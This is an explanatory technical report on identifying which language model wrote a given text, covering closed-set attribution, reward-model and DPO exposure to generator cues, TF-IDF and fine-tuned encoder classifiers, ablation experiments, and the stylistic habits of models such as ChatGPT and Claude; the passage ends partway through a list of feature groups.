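# Identifying Which Language Model Wrote a Response from Its Text Alone

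## The task and the terms it needs

Language model attribution is the task of identifying which language model wrote a text from the text alone. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT and Claude for ways to cope with loneliness. One answer acknowledges that loneliness can be challenging, gives eleven numbered suggestions, each with a short title and a sentence or two of explanation, and ends with a reminder that everyone experiences loneliness differently. The other has a one-line introduction and seven numbered headings covering 27 short bullet points, most of which are bare instructions such as "Keep a journal". Both recommend friends, volunteering, exercise, therapy and a pet. The task is to determine which model wrote which answer.

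*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) includes this pair. The explanations came from ChatGPT (GPT-4o at the time) and the bullet points from Claude (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Bullet points alone don't identify Claude, however. When the same two models were asked whether polar bears could migrate to new habitats, Claude wrote a single four-sentence paragraph and ChatGPT again produced a numbered list. No single habit reliably identifies a model, so attribution has to combine many clues, most of them weak.

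The model that wrote a text is its *generator*. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) define the task formally in *Who's Behind the Text?*. One of $K$ candidate models produces a text $y$ under a generation condition $g$, which is everything besides the model's identity that shapes the text, including the subject, the prompt and the available context. Attribution means identifying that model from $y$. Much of the difficulty comes from $g$. If all the examples from one model were recipes and all those from another were legal advice, a program could separate the two perfectly by subject without learning anything about the models. Careful experiments therefore give every candidate the same prompts.

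### What counts as a right answer

Most work on the problem is *closed-set attribution*, in which the investigator fixes a list of candidate generators and assumes that one of them wrote the text. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) contrasts this with the open-class problem, where the true author may be missing from the list. A closed-set system cannot answer "none of these", so it will assign a text from an unlisted model to one of the listed ones, sometimes with high confidence. Its accuracy figure therefore applies only to texts whose generator is on the list.

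The list also determines the *chance level*, the accuracy of guessing at random. This is 50% with two equally common candidates and 20% with five, so an accuracy of 60% is poor with two candidates but a strong sign of a real signal with five. When the candidates are not equally common, a better baseline is the accuracy of always naming the most common one. If 80% of the texts come from one model, always naming that model gives 80% accuracy.

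An answer can also be right at one level of detail and wrong at another, so an accuracy figure is incomplete without its level. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, score each answer separately for the *lab* (Anthropic), the *family* (Claude Opus) and the *exact model* (Claude Opus 5.5). They gave texts from 34 generators and 11 labs to five current models, with no list of candidates. The most accurate, Claude Fable 5.2, got the lab right for 60% of the texts, the family for 41% and the exact model for 11%.

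Papers use "family" in different senses. For Ko and colleagues, a family is all of GPT or all of Claude, which is close to what Desai and colleagues call the lab. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated code, defines a family as related models that share an architecture and a training philosophy but differ in size, capabilities or specialization. It favours attributing code to a family because the number of individual models keeps growing. In this report, "family" means a narrower group than all of Claude, such as Claude Opus.

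### Three neighbouring tasks

Detecting AI-generated text means deciding whether a human or an AI wrote it, which doesn't identify the specific model. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats identifying the model, which it calls attribution or model sourcing, as a special case separate from ordinary detection.

Attribution also differs from reading a watermark. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a watermark as a signal that someone deliberately embeds so that a detector with the matching key can verify it later, and a fingerprint as characteristics the model already has. Attribution relies on fingerprints, so it works even when no provider has embedded a watermark, but its conclusions are only probable.

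The third related task is identifying a live system by questioning it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using as few as eight specially chosen queries. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, call this active fingerprinting, and call it passive when the investigator sees outputs but does not control the queries. Attribution from a text is passive, so the investigator has to work with the text available, even if the prompt drew out little that would identify the model.

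### Why the generator matters

One reason to identify the model behind a text is to investigate misuse. If a text is part of a fraud or a disinformation campaign, knowing only that a machine wrote it is of little use to an investigator, but knowing which model wrote it helps identify the provider. In their work on cyberattacks, Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which analysts at the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek as the model behind an intrusion. The analysts used session logs that the attacker had exposed by accident. Without such logs, a defender has only what the attacking system wrote and did.

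Another motive is to detect *distillation*, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Students can inherit a teacher's style, so an attribution that names the wrong model may still identify the teacher. Distillation is also a commercial concern. Desai and colleagues recount that Anthropic has reported distillation attacks on Claude by the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

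Many evaluations ask a person or a model to compare two answers with the names of the models that wrote them removed. The comparison is blind only if the judge cannot recognize which model wrote each answer from the text itself. A judge who can may favour one model, knowingly or not, and this bias will not be visible in the scores.

The same worry applies to training data, and above all to the data from which models learn what people prefer.

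### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. The label may come from a human annotator or from another language model. The two answers on loneliness would become a preference pair once somebody picked the better one. They would form a *mixed-source pair* because different models wrote them. Two answers sampled from the same model form a *same-source pair*.

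Developers use such pairs to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, intended as a measure of quality. They can then train a chat model to produce responses that get high scores. The pairs contain no scores, however, only choices, and something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise comparisons. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of the two responses. The probability that a judge prefers response 1 is

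$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point below, in which case the next update pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

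The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out. The difference can come from any feature that sets the two responses apart, not only their quality. A *generator cue* is any feature of a response that reveals its generator but has no bearing by itself on how good the response is, such as an opening word that the generator often uses. In a mixed-source pair, such cues are part of the difference, so a reward model may learn to score the source instead of the quality.

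*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on the pairs directly and does without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the training, the reference model. The score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a comparison between the two:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. A response scores high if the model has become more likely to write it during training. (The full derivation has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels when the scores are subtracted.) DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry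 formula and minimizes the same loss. In principle, it is therefore equally exposed to generator cues, but the language model itself learns from the pairs.

### Where the task came from

Attribution is much older than language models. Its best-known success concerns the *Federalist Papers*, essays written in 1787 and 1788 in support of the US Constitution. Twelve of them could plausibly have been written by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. Average sentence length didn't help to tell the two apart, since Hamilton's was 34.55 words and Madison's was 34.59. In the early 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted filler words instead. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, which Time magazine put at 18 times Madison's rate. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison had written all twelve. They preferred filler words for a reason that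 still holds: how often they appear depends mostly on the writer, whereas the rate of a word like "war" depends on the subject of the essay.

The task also has origins in computer vision. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) set up a game called "Name That Dataset," in which the player sees an image and says which of twelve well-known research collections it came from. Their best program got 39% right, against 8% by chance, and accuracy was still rising as they added training images. When they used only images of cars cropped from five of the collections, a program identified the source of 61% of them, against 20% by chance. Each collection had a recognizable signature, even though the creators of many had tried to make them as varied as possible. Torralba and Efros were interested in the accuracy only as a measure of bias in the data. Sun and colleagues cite later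 work in this line as the inspiration for their own experiments on language models. Testing a preference dataset for generator cues follows the same logic.

Uchendu, Le and colleagues (2020) applied the question to neural text generators in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*. They gave the headlines of 1,066 news articles, mostly about politics, to eight systems, including GPT-2, and added the original articles as a ninth source. The best method used simple linguistic statistics, such as word counts and the frequency of "a", "an" and "the". It reached an average F1 score of 0.90 and beat all five neural networks tested. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed attributions. *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed that generated text can also reveal modelling choices made in building its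 generator.

These results are a poor guide to how hard the task is now. Some of the generators of 2020 were easy to spot because they wrote badly. Texts from one of them, XLM, averaged 441 words in about four sentences. Current chat models all write fluently, so a method has to find less obvious differences.

### Classifiers, encoders and held-out data

The standard tool is a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. Here the examples are texts, each labelled with the name of its generator. A classifier computes with numbers, so the first step is to convert the text into numbers. A simple method is *TF-IDF*, which gives a high weight to each word or word pair that is frequent in this text and rare across the others. A more powerful method is an *encoder*, a neural network that converts the whole text into a vector (a list of perhaps several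 thousand numbers) so that similar texts get similar vectors.

A final layer then converts the vector into one score $z_k$ for each candidate, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier chooses the candidate with the highest probability. With only two candidates, the expression reduces to $\sigma(z_1 - z_2)$, the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A source classifier is therefore similar to a reward model. Both can start from a pretrained network that represents the text, and both learn from labels which features of that representation to weigh, but they use different labels.

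Encoders are pretrained on large amounts of text, from which they learn general patterns of language. *Fine-tuning* continues that training on a narrower task, here predicting the generator's name, so that the vectors reflect the features that separate the candidates. Fine-tuning a pretrained network takes far fewer labelled examples than training one from scratch.

A large network can memorize its training examples, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence that it can classify new texts. Researchers therefore keep some labelled texts, the *held-out data*, out of training and measure accuracy on those alone. The 97.1% accuracy that Sun and colleagues report for five chat models is for held-out responses. Held-out texts usually come from the same model versions as the training texts, and from the same prompts or the same kind of prompts. Texts in real use seldom match the training texts this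 closely. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the texts a classifier learned from and those it is later used on, such as a new subject or a newer release of the same model. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data doesn't show how well a classifier will perform under such a shift.

Researchers use *ablation* to find out what a classifier relied on, which accuracy alone does not show. They remove one kind of information from the texts, such as all the formatting, then train and test the classifier again and measure how much its accuracy falls.

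## Training a classifier on labelled responses

The usual approach to closed-set attribution is to train a classifier on responses from each candidate model. Investigators can prompt every candidate for new samples, on any subject and in any quantity, and know for certain which model wrote each one, whereas a scholar studying a disputed essay has only the writing that the possible authors left behind. Training the classifier takes little effort with current tools, but collecting the samples needs more care, because a classifier trained on a badly collected set can reach near-perfect accuracy using differences unrelated to how the models write.

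### The procedure and how it goes wrong

The investigator starts with a list of candidate models, which should name exact versions. Providers sometimes replace the model behind a product name, so "ChatGPT" without a version or date doesn't define a class that anyone could sample again. The list should also include every model that could plausibly have written the texts, since a closed-set classifier can only choose from the list.

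Next, every candidate model answers the same prompts, so that the classifier can't identify the model from the subject of a text. If ChatGPT's texts were all school essays and Claude's were all programming help, the classifier could tell them apart by subject alone. Accuracy on held-out texts wouldn't reveal the problem, because those texts would differ in subject in the same way.

Some features depend more on a text's topic than others. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish one model's texts from human texts across ten kinds of writing. Classifiers using short sequences of words had an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.88 for sequences of parts of speech (such as adjective, noun, verb) and 0.96 for sequences of characters. They think word sequences did worst because the topic strongly influences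 them.

To build their benchmark, Ko and colleagues started with human texts, such as news articles, and gave five models only the headline or a similar description, with an instruction to write 90 to 220 words of plain prose. They kept a prompt only if all five answers passed the same checks. If they had dropped only the failed answers, a model that often failed on a certain subject would have had fewer answers on it, and a classifier could have used the topic to help identify the model.

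The settings for generating text should also be the same for all candidates where possible. These include temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart four sampling methods applied to a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its best accuracy for any two methods was 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. For five temperatures, it reached 37.9%, where guessing gives 20%. These settings therefore leave a detectable signal, but it is weak compared with the differences between models.

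Labelling is easy because the investigator knows which model returned each response. Some responses need cleaning before training, because an answer that names the model's maker reveals the label outright, as does an error message that only one provider's service produces.

All responses to the same prompt should go together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a classifier that has memorized one answer may correctly label a similar one in the test data without having learned anything that would help on a new prompt. This risk is greatest when each model has answered each prompt several times, because a model tends to repeat itself. Sun and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt using ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in words between two texts from 0 to 1. Pairs from the same model averaged 0.66, and pairs from different models averaged 0.50. With a single answer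 per model, the effect of splitting up a prompt's responses is harder to predict. It could even lower accuracy, because the training data would then contain answers on a test text's subject only from other models.

The investigator then trains the classifier. If they also have to choose its settings, a third set of texts, separate from the training and test sets, is useful for comparing them, because choosing the settings that do best on the test texts makes the reported accuracy slightly too high. Ko and colleagues divided 34,000 prompts into 30,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for the final test.

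Results should include the accuracy, the chance level and, ideally, a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier named each candidate for each true generator. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one model. With five equally common candidates, for example, a classifier that always recognizes four of them and recognizes the fifth only half the time still has an accuracy of 90%.

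### The experiment by Sun and colleagues

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Sun and colleagues compared three groups of models. The first group was five chat systems, in versions from 2024: GPT-4o (the August release), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October release), Grok 2 (in beta), Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers collected these systems' answers between November 2024 and February 2025. The second group was four smaller models with downloadable weights that their developers had trained to follow instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral v3 7B. The third group was the *base* versions of the same four, which had been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

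Each model produced 11,000 texts, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The prompts for the chat systems and instruction-trained models came from UltraChat, a large collection of dialogues and instructions. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so they received prompts from FineWeb, a collection of web text for training language models.

The classifier had two parts. The first was LLM2vec, an encoder made from a language model of the same general type as those behind chat systems. It computed a vector for each of the first 512 *tokens* in a response. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, each about three-quarters of an English word. The average of these vectors represented the response. The second part was the usual final layer, called a classification head, which turned the average into scores.

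Fine-tuning all the weights of a large encoder is expensive, so Sun and colleagues used a shortcut called LoRA. It leaves each large weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the chosen thickness of 16, the matrices $B$ and $A$ for it would together contain about 131,000, or 1/128 as many. Training went through the data three times in batches of eight responses, which comes to 18,750 updates for the five chat systems.

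The classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the validation responses from the chat systems, 96.3% of those from the instruction-trained models, and 87.3% of those from the base models. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the chat systems and 25% for the other two groups. The chat system figure is based on 5,000 responses, so its sampling error is roughly half a percentage point either way.

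Sun and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for every pair of models within a group. For the chat systems, the accuracies in percent were:

| | Claude | Grok | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.3 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Claude | | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Grok | | | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Gemini | | | | 99.9 |

ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the hardest pair to tell apart, and the confusion matrix for all five systems shows the same pattern. The classifier mistook 3.8% of DeepSeek's responses for ChatGPT's and 2.1% of ChatGPT's for DeepSeek's. It recognized Claude's responses most reliably, at 99.5%.

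The results for the four smaller models, again in percent, were:

| Candidates | Instruction-trained | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gemma | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama, Qwen | 97.8 | 81.7 |
| Llama, Mistral | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| Gemma, Qwen | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Gemma, Mistral | 99.9 | 98.4 |
| Qwen, Mistral | 96.1 | 95.7 |
| All four | 96.3 | 87.3 |

The four-way classifier is less accurate on base models mostly because it confuses Qwen and Llama. It labelled 20.9% of base Qwen's texts as Llama's and 16.2% of base Llama's texts as Qwen's, but identified 96.6% of Gemma's texts correctly.

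Training a model as an assistant may well be part of what makes it recognizable, but this comparison can't establish that, because the two groups answered different prompts and used different generation settings. The instruction-trained models always chose the most probable next token, while the base models sampled with some randomness and a penalty on repetition.

Adding candidates makes the task somewhat harder. In a first test with ten models, the five chat systems and five instruction-trained ones, accuracy was 92.2%, against 10% by chance. These models are now old, but the method still works on newer ones as long as the test texts resemble the training texts. Ko and colleagues reran it on five model families and got 99.6% accuracy. Models from the same family are considerably harder to tell apart.

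### A simple classifier worked by hand

Logistic regression on TF-IDF values is simple enough to do on paper, unlike a fine-tuned encoder, which makes its decision through billions of multiplications that nobody can follow. The example below has two candidates, ChatGPT and Claude, and uses only the phrases "certainly", "such as" and "based on". Sun and colleagues found the first two to be typical of ChatGPT and the third of Claude, but all the numbers in the example are invented.

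In its basic form, the TF-IDF value of a phrase is

$$n \times \ln \frac{N}{d}$$

where $n$ is how often the phrase occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of training texts and $d$ is the number of training texts that contain the phrase. Suppose there are 1,000 training texts, and that "certainly" occurs in 100 of them, "such as" in 500 and "based on" in 200. The text to attribute contains "certainly" once, "such as" twice and "based on" once. The three values are then $\ln 10 = 2.30$, $2 \ln 2 = 1.39$ and $\ln 5 = 1.61$. A single "certainly" counts for more than two uses of "such as", because fewer texts contain it.

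The classifier has one weight for each combination of phrase and candidate. It multiplies each value by the weight and adds up the results for each candidate:

| Phrase | TF-IDF value | Weight for ChatGPT | Weight for Claude | Adds to ChatGPT | Adds to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certainly | 2.30 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.84 | −0.46 |
| such as | 1.39 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| based on | 1.61 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.64 | 1.45 |
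| Score | | | | 1.89 | 1.13 |

The logistic function then turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{ChatGPT}) = \sigma(1.89 - 1.13) = \sigma(0.76) \approx 0.68$$

The classifier would pick ChatGPT, but with low confidence. If the same text lacked "certainly", the scores would be 0.05 for ChatGPT and 1.59 for Claude, the probability of ChatGPT would drop to 18%, and the classifier would pick Claude. One word can change the prediction here because the example uses only three phrases. A real classifier uses thousands, so a single word seldom changes its prediction.

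Training finds the weights. Suppose that ChatGPT did write this text. The classifier gave the right answer a probability of 0.68, which is 0.32 short of certainty. The update raises each of ChatGPT's weights by that shortfall times the phrase's TF-IDF value times a small step size, and lowers Claude's weights by the same amounts. With a step size of 0.1, ChatGPT's weight for "certainly" goes from 0.80 to 0.87 and Claude's from −0.20 to −0.27. After many such updates, a phrase that one model favours has a high weight for that model, and a phrase that both use equally often has about the same weight for each. (Standard software smooths the TF-IDF formula a little and scales each text's values to a common length, but the principle is the same.)

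Sun and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind on single words and word pairs. It identified the right chat system 85.5% of the time and the right instruction-trained model 83.7% of the time. An investigator can also read the classifier's weights to check the data. In this experiment, the phrases with the highest weights were mostly connecting words and stock openings. Topic words like "recipe" or "plaintiff" at the top of the list would suggest that the candidates had answered different prompts.

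### What a more expensive classifier adds

Sun and colleagues repeated their main experiment with four older encoders in place of LLM2vec. Accuracies are in percent:

| Classifier | Chat systems | Instruction-trained | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 85.5 | 83.7 | – |
| T5 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 67.9 |
| ELMo | 90.8 | 91.0 | 69.8 |
| BERT | 91.1 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-2 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 80.2 |
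| LLM2vec | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |

The methods are listed in the table roughly in order of how much computing power they need, from least to most. Logistic regression runs on an ordinary laptop. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) come in versions with around a hundred million weights, which are small enough to fine-tune on one modest graphics processor. The LLM2vec-type encoders that Ko and colleagues used for their rerun have seven billion weights and need much more powerful hardware, even with LoRA.

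On the chat systems, the simple classifier is 85.5% accurate and LLM2vec is 97.1% accurate, so the simple classifier makes five times as many errors. Part of this gap arises because the simple classifier uses only words, while LLM2vec also receives punctuation and formatting. When Sun and colleagues removed special characters from the responses before training LLM2vec, its accuracy was 95.1%, which is a fairer comparison with the simple classifier. Much of that accuracy still comes from vocabulary, since LLM2vec reached 88.9% even when they shuffled the words in each response.

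The differences between T5, ELMo and BERT on the chat systems are about as large as the sampling error, so they are little evidence of which encoder is better. The choice matters more for the base models, where GPT-2 scored 14 points higher than BERT, and LLM2vec scored seven points higher than GPT-2. A stronger encoder seems to help most when the generators are hard to tell apart.

A specialized text encoder isn't always worth the extra computation. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared three ways of representing texts for a classifier that had to tell apart several language models and human writers. Accuracy was 86.7% with plain word counts, 86.8% with TF-IDF, and 86.5% with vectors from LUAR, an encoder made for recognizing authors.

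McGovern and colleagues also got good results from features that take little computation. They counted *n-grams*, short sequences of neighbouring characters, words or parts of speech, and kept at most 2,000 features for each of these three levels. Their classifier used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It had 90 trees and trained on about 5,000 texts. Its F1 score averaged 0.94 when the possible sources were human writers, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5, and 0.91 when Claude replaced Flan-T5.

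These scores are not directly comparable with Sun and colleagues' accuracies, because they come from choosing among only three candidates, one of them human, and the models were from 2023 or earlier. The scores do support McGovern and colleagues' advice that anyone who publishes a dataset for detecting machine text should also test a simple classifier on it.

Running both kinds of classifier on the same texts also helps show how the models' writing differs. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) used a logistic regression on the frequencies of word fragments and a fine-tuned encoder, DeBERTaV3. If the regression succeeds, the models differ in vocabulary, but if only the encoder succeeds, they differ in patterns beyond word frequency, such as word order.

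The accuracy needed depends on the purpose. An investigator who wants to know whether two large sets of responses differ can start with TF-IDF, because 85% accuracy, where chance is 20%, is enough to show a difference. One error in seven is a lot when identifying the model that wrote a single text, so the larger encoder is worth the extra compute for that task.

### How many training examples

Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on sets of different sizes, from ten responses per model to the full 10,000. Accuracy was 40.3% even with ten, rose with every increase, and had levelled off by about 10,000.

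The two versions of the paper differ on which models this last figure refers to. The preprint gives it for the instruction-trained models and compares it with a chance level of 20%, but that group has four models, so chance is 25%. The published version gives it for the five chat systems, for which 20% is correct. With ten examples per model, the classifier therefore beats chance by 15 percentage points if the figure is for the instruction-trained models, and by 20 if it is for the chat systems.

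Ko and colleagues give a finer breakdown for the same type of classifier. They trained it on texts from five newer models and tested it on texts of the same kind:

| Training texts per model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.4 |
| 3,000 | 98.4 |
| 5,000 | 98.9 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 |
| 15,000 | 99.3 |
| 30,000 | 99.5 |

A classifier gets nearly all of its accuracy from the first 3,000 training texts per model, which bring its error rate down to 1.6%. Training on ten times as many lowers the error rate to 0.5%, which may or may not justify the cost of generating them. More data helps more when the test texts differ from the training texts.

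How much data a classifier needs also depends on how it is trained. Another method in the same comparison used the same encoder but learned to place texts from one model close together and texts from different models far apart, rather than to predict labels directly. It then assigned each new text to the nearest group. This method scored 48.6% with 1,000 texts per model and 98.3%, close to the others, with 10,000. An investigator with few examples is better off with a classifier that learns to predict the labels directly.

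### How long the text has to be

Longer responses contain more clues for the classifier to combine. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting every response off after a fixed number of tokens. Accuracy rose as the limit increased and began to level off beyond 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words.

Classifiers given only the first token of each response still reached around 50% accuracy for both the chat systems and the instruction-trained models. Chat models often open with a stock word, such as ChatGPT's "Certainly", and the most common ones vary by model. So 50 words from the middle of a response may be harder to attribute than the first 50.

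Sun and colleagues also tested responses that were short because the prompt asked for brevity, rather than because someone had cut them. When the four instruction-trained models were told to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Ko and colleagues reached accuracies above 99% on plain prose of 90 to 220 words. McGovern and colleagues used texts of 300 to 500 words and warned that shorter ones might not contain enough signal for their method. For fine-tuned encoders, about 100 words seem to be enough when there are few candidate models and the test texts resemble the training texts.

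If one candidate model writes twice as much as the others, a classifier may learn to identify it by length and then fail on any prompt that fixes the length. Asking for a set length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ko and colleagues imposed length limits, and Claude's texts still averaged 199 words to Mistral's 162.

### How people compare

People are much less accurate than classifiers at this task. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, Sun and the other researchers tried to tell two models apart themselves and were right only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their classifier was at least 97.2% accurate for every pair of chat systems.

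The classifier was trained on 10,000 labelled examples from each model, far more than a person could study. It can also use differences too small for a reader to notice. In the responses Sun and colleagues collected, for example, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four systems.

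## Finding out which features of the text identify the model

A classifier that recognizes 99.5% of Claude's responses might be relying on how rarely Claude writes "the", its plain bullet points, the advice it gives, or all of these. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities with ablation, which means removing one kind of information from all the texts and retraining the classifier. If accuracy barely changes, the altered texts still contain enough clues to identify the models.

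Training a new classifier is essential. The old one might fail on unformatted texts because it learned to depend on formatting, even if the words are enough to identify the model. Testing the old classifier on altered texts is also useful, but it measures how robust that classifier is to the alteration, and its results can differ greatly from the new classifier's.

The procedure also works in reverse, by keeping one kind of information and deleting everything else. Removing a feature measures what it adds to the others, while isolating it measures how well it identifies the model alone. The two tests can give opposite impressions of how much a feature matters, because clues overlap. Suppose one model always opens with "Certainly" and always puts its list titles in bold, and no other candidate does either. Deleting just one of these clues doesn't reduce accuracy, because the other still identifies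 the model. Yet when either clue is isolated, it is enough to identify the model.

### Words, word order and formatting

Sun and colleagues ran ablations of both types on their three groups of models and also had another model rewrite the responses. For each version in the table, they trained and tested a separate classifier. Accuracies are in percent:

| Version of the responses | Chat systems | Instruction-trained | Base |
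|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Special characters removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| Same, with words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Same, with letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarized | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| *Chance level* | *20* | *25* | *25* |

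The special characters include punctuation, extra white space and the symbols of Markdown, the notation chat models use for formatting (such as two asterisks on each side of a phrase to make it bold). Removing them leaves a plain string of words. This lowered accuracy by only two points for the chat systems, but that was a large relative increase in the error rate, from 2.9% to 4.9%. For the base models, accuracy fell by twelve points. They mostly write plain text, so the drop probably comes from losing punctuation and spacing rather than Markdown.

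Shuffling the words in a response preserves only which words the model used and how often. On shuffled responses from the chat systems, the large encoder scores 88.9%, only slightly better than the simple logistic regression at 85.5%.

Shuffling the letters lowered accuracy to 39.1%. The five chat systems use letters in almost identical proportions, so there was little left to learn from. However, an encoder pretrained on ordinary language processes scrambled letters poorly, so the low accuracy could also mean that the classifier failed to use information that remained.

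For the formatting-only version, Sun and colleagues replaced all ordinary text with "xxx" and kept six elements: bold, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks. A classifier given only this version still identified the right chat system 73.1% of the time. Formatting is therefore a strong clue, though the 95.1% result alone would suggest otherwise. The classifier can almost do without it because the words carry most of the same information.

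### Asking for short or plain answers

An investigator can also change the prompt instead of the finished response. Besides the 100-word limit, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by about three points, Sun and colleagues tested telling the models to write plain text without bold, italics, lists or any other markup. This lowered accuracy on the four instruction-trained models from 96.3% to 91.4%. They did not report either test for the five chat systems.

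The plain-text answers kept their punctuation, yet the classifier did slightly worse on them than on responses without any special characters (93.8%). This is probably because the instruction changes what a model writes as well as how it formats it. When asked for alternatives to Brie in a recipe, ChatGPT gave a numbered list of five cheeses, each with an explanation. When told to use plain text, it named two cheeses in two sentences. Llama 3.1 8B dropped its numbers and bold type but still wrote one line per cheese, with the name, a colon and a description. Such an instruction therefore removes some differences between models but adds another, in how each model complies.

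Sampling settings leave only a weak trace by comparison, so the preferences for certain words belong mostly to the models themselves.

### The habits of ChatGPT and Claude in 2024

The weights of the logistic regression show which words those were. ChatGPT favoured "overall" as well as "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "here" and "according to" as well as "based on".

The models also used different stock openings, which is why the first token alone was so informative. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly" or "Below is", whereas Claude tended to refer to the material in the prompt, with openings like "According to the text".

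The two systems also formatted lists differently. ChatGPT usually put the key phrase of each item in bold and added headings. Claude used simple numbers and bullet points, and many of its responses had no bold text or headings. Gemini 1.5 Pro stood out among the five chat systems for its italics.

Sun and colleagues then asked a language model to describe the differences. It received 35 pairs of responses without the models' names, analysed each pair, and condensed the analyses into five points about each model. They repeated this with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini as the judge. All four judges found that ChatGPT explained more and used more formatting, and that Claude was more concise. They agreed less about tone. Claude called ChatGPT's tone authoritative and formal, while Grok called it warm and inviting. Countable features are therefore a safer basis for attribution than a judge's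 impression of tone.

Models' habits change between versions, so these features are not a checklist for identifying current models. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written fiction, points out that GPT-5.4 uses the em dash, for years a well-known sign of AI writing, much less than earlier versions did.

### Four groups of features in eight model families

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, separated the clues more systematically and on newer models. They took one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and gave all eight the same 799 prompts. They then described every response with four groups of features:

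- *Behavioral* features are 25 counts and ratios that describe the layout of a response, such as its length, its headings and list items, its punctuation and how often it repeats itself.
- *Stylometric* features describe vocabulary and grammar in general terms. They include the variety of words, the share of pronouns, and short sequences of parts of speech.
- *Lexical* features are TF-IDF values for words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters, up to 10,000 in all.
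- *Semantic* features are the 1,536 numbers that a general-purpose encoder from OpenAI assigns to the response. Modarres and colleagues did not fine-tune this encoder.

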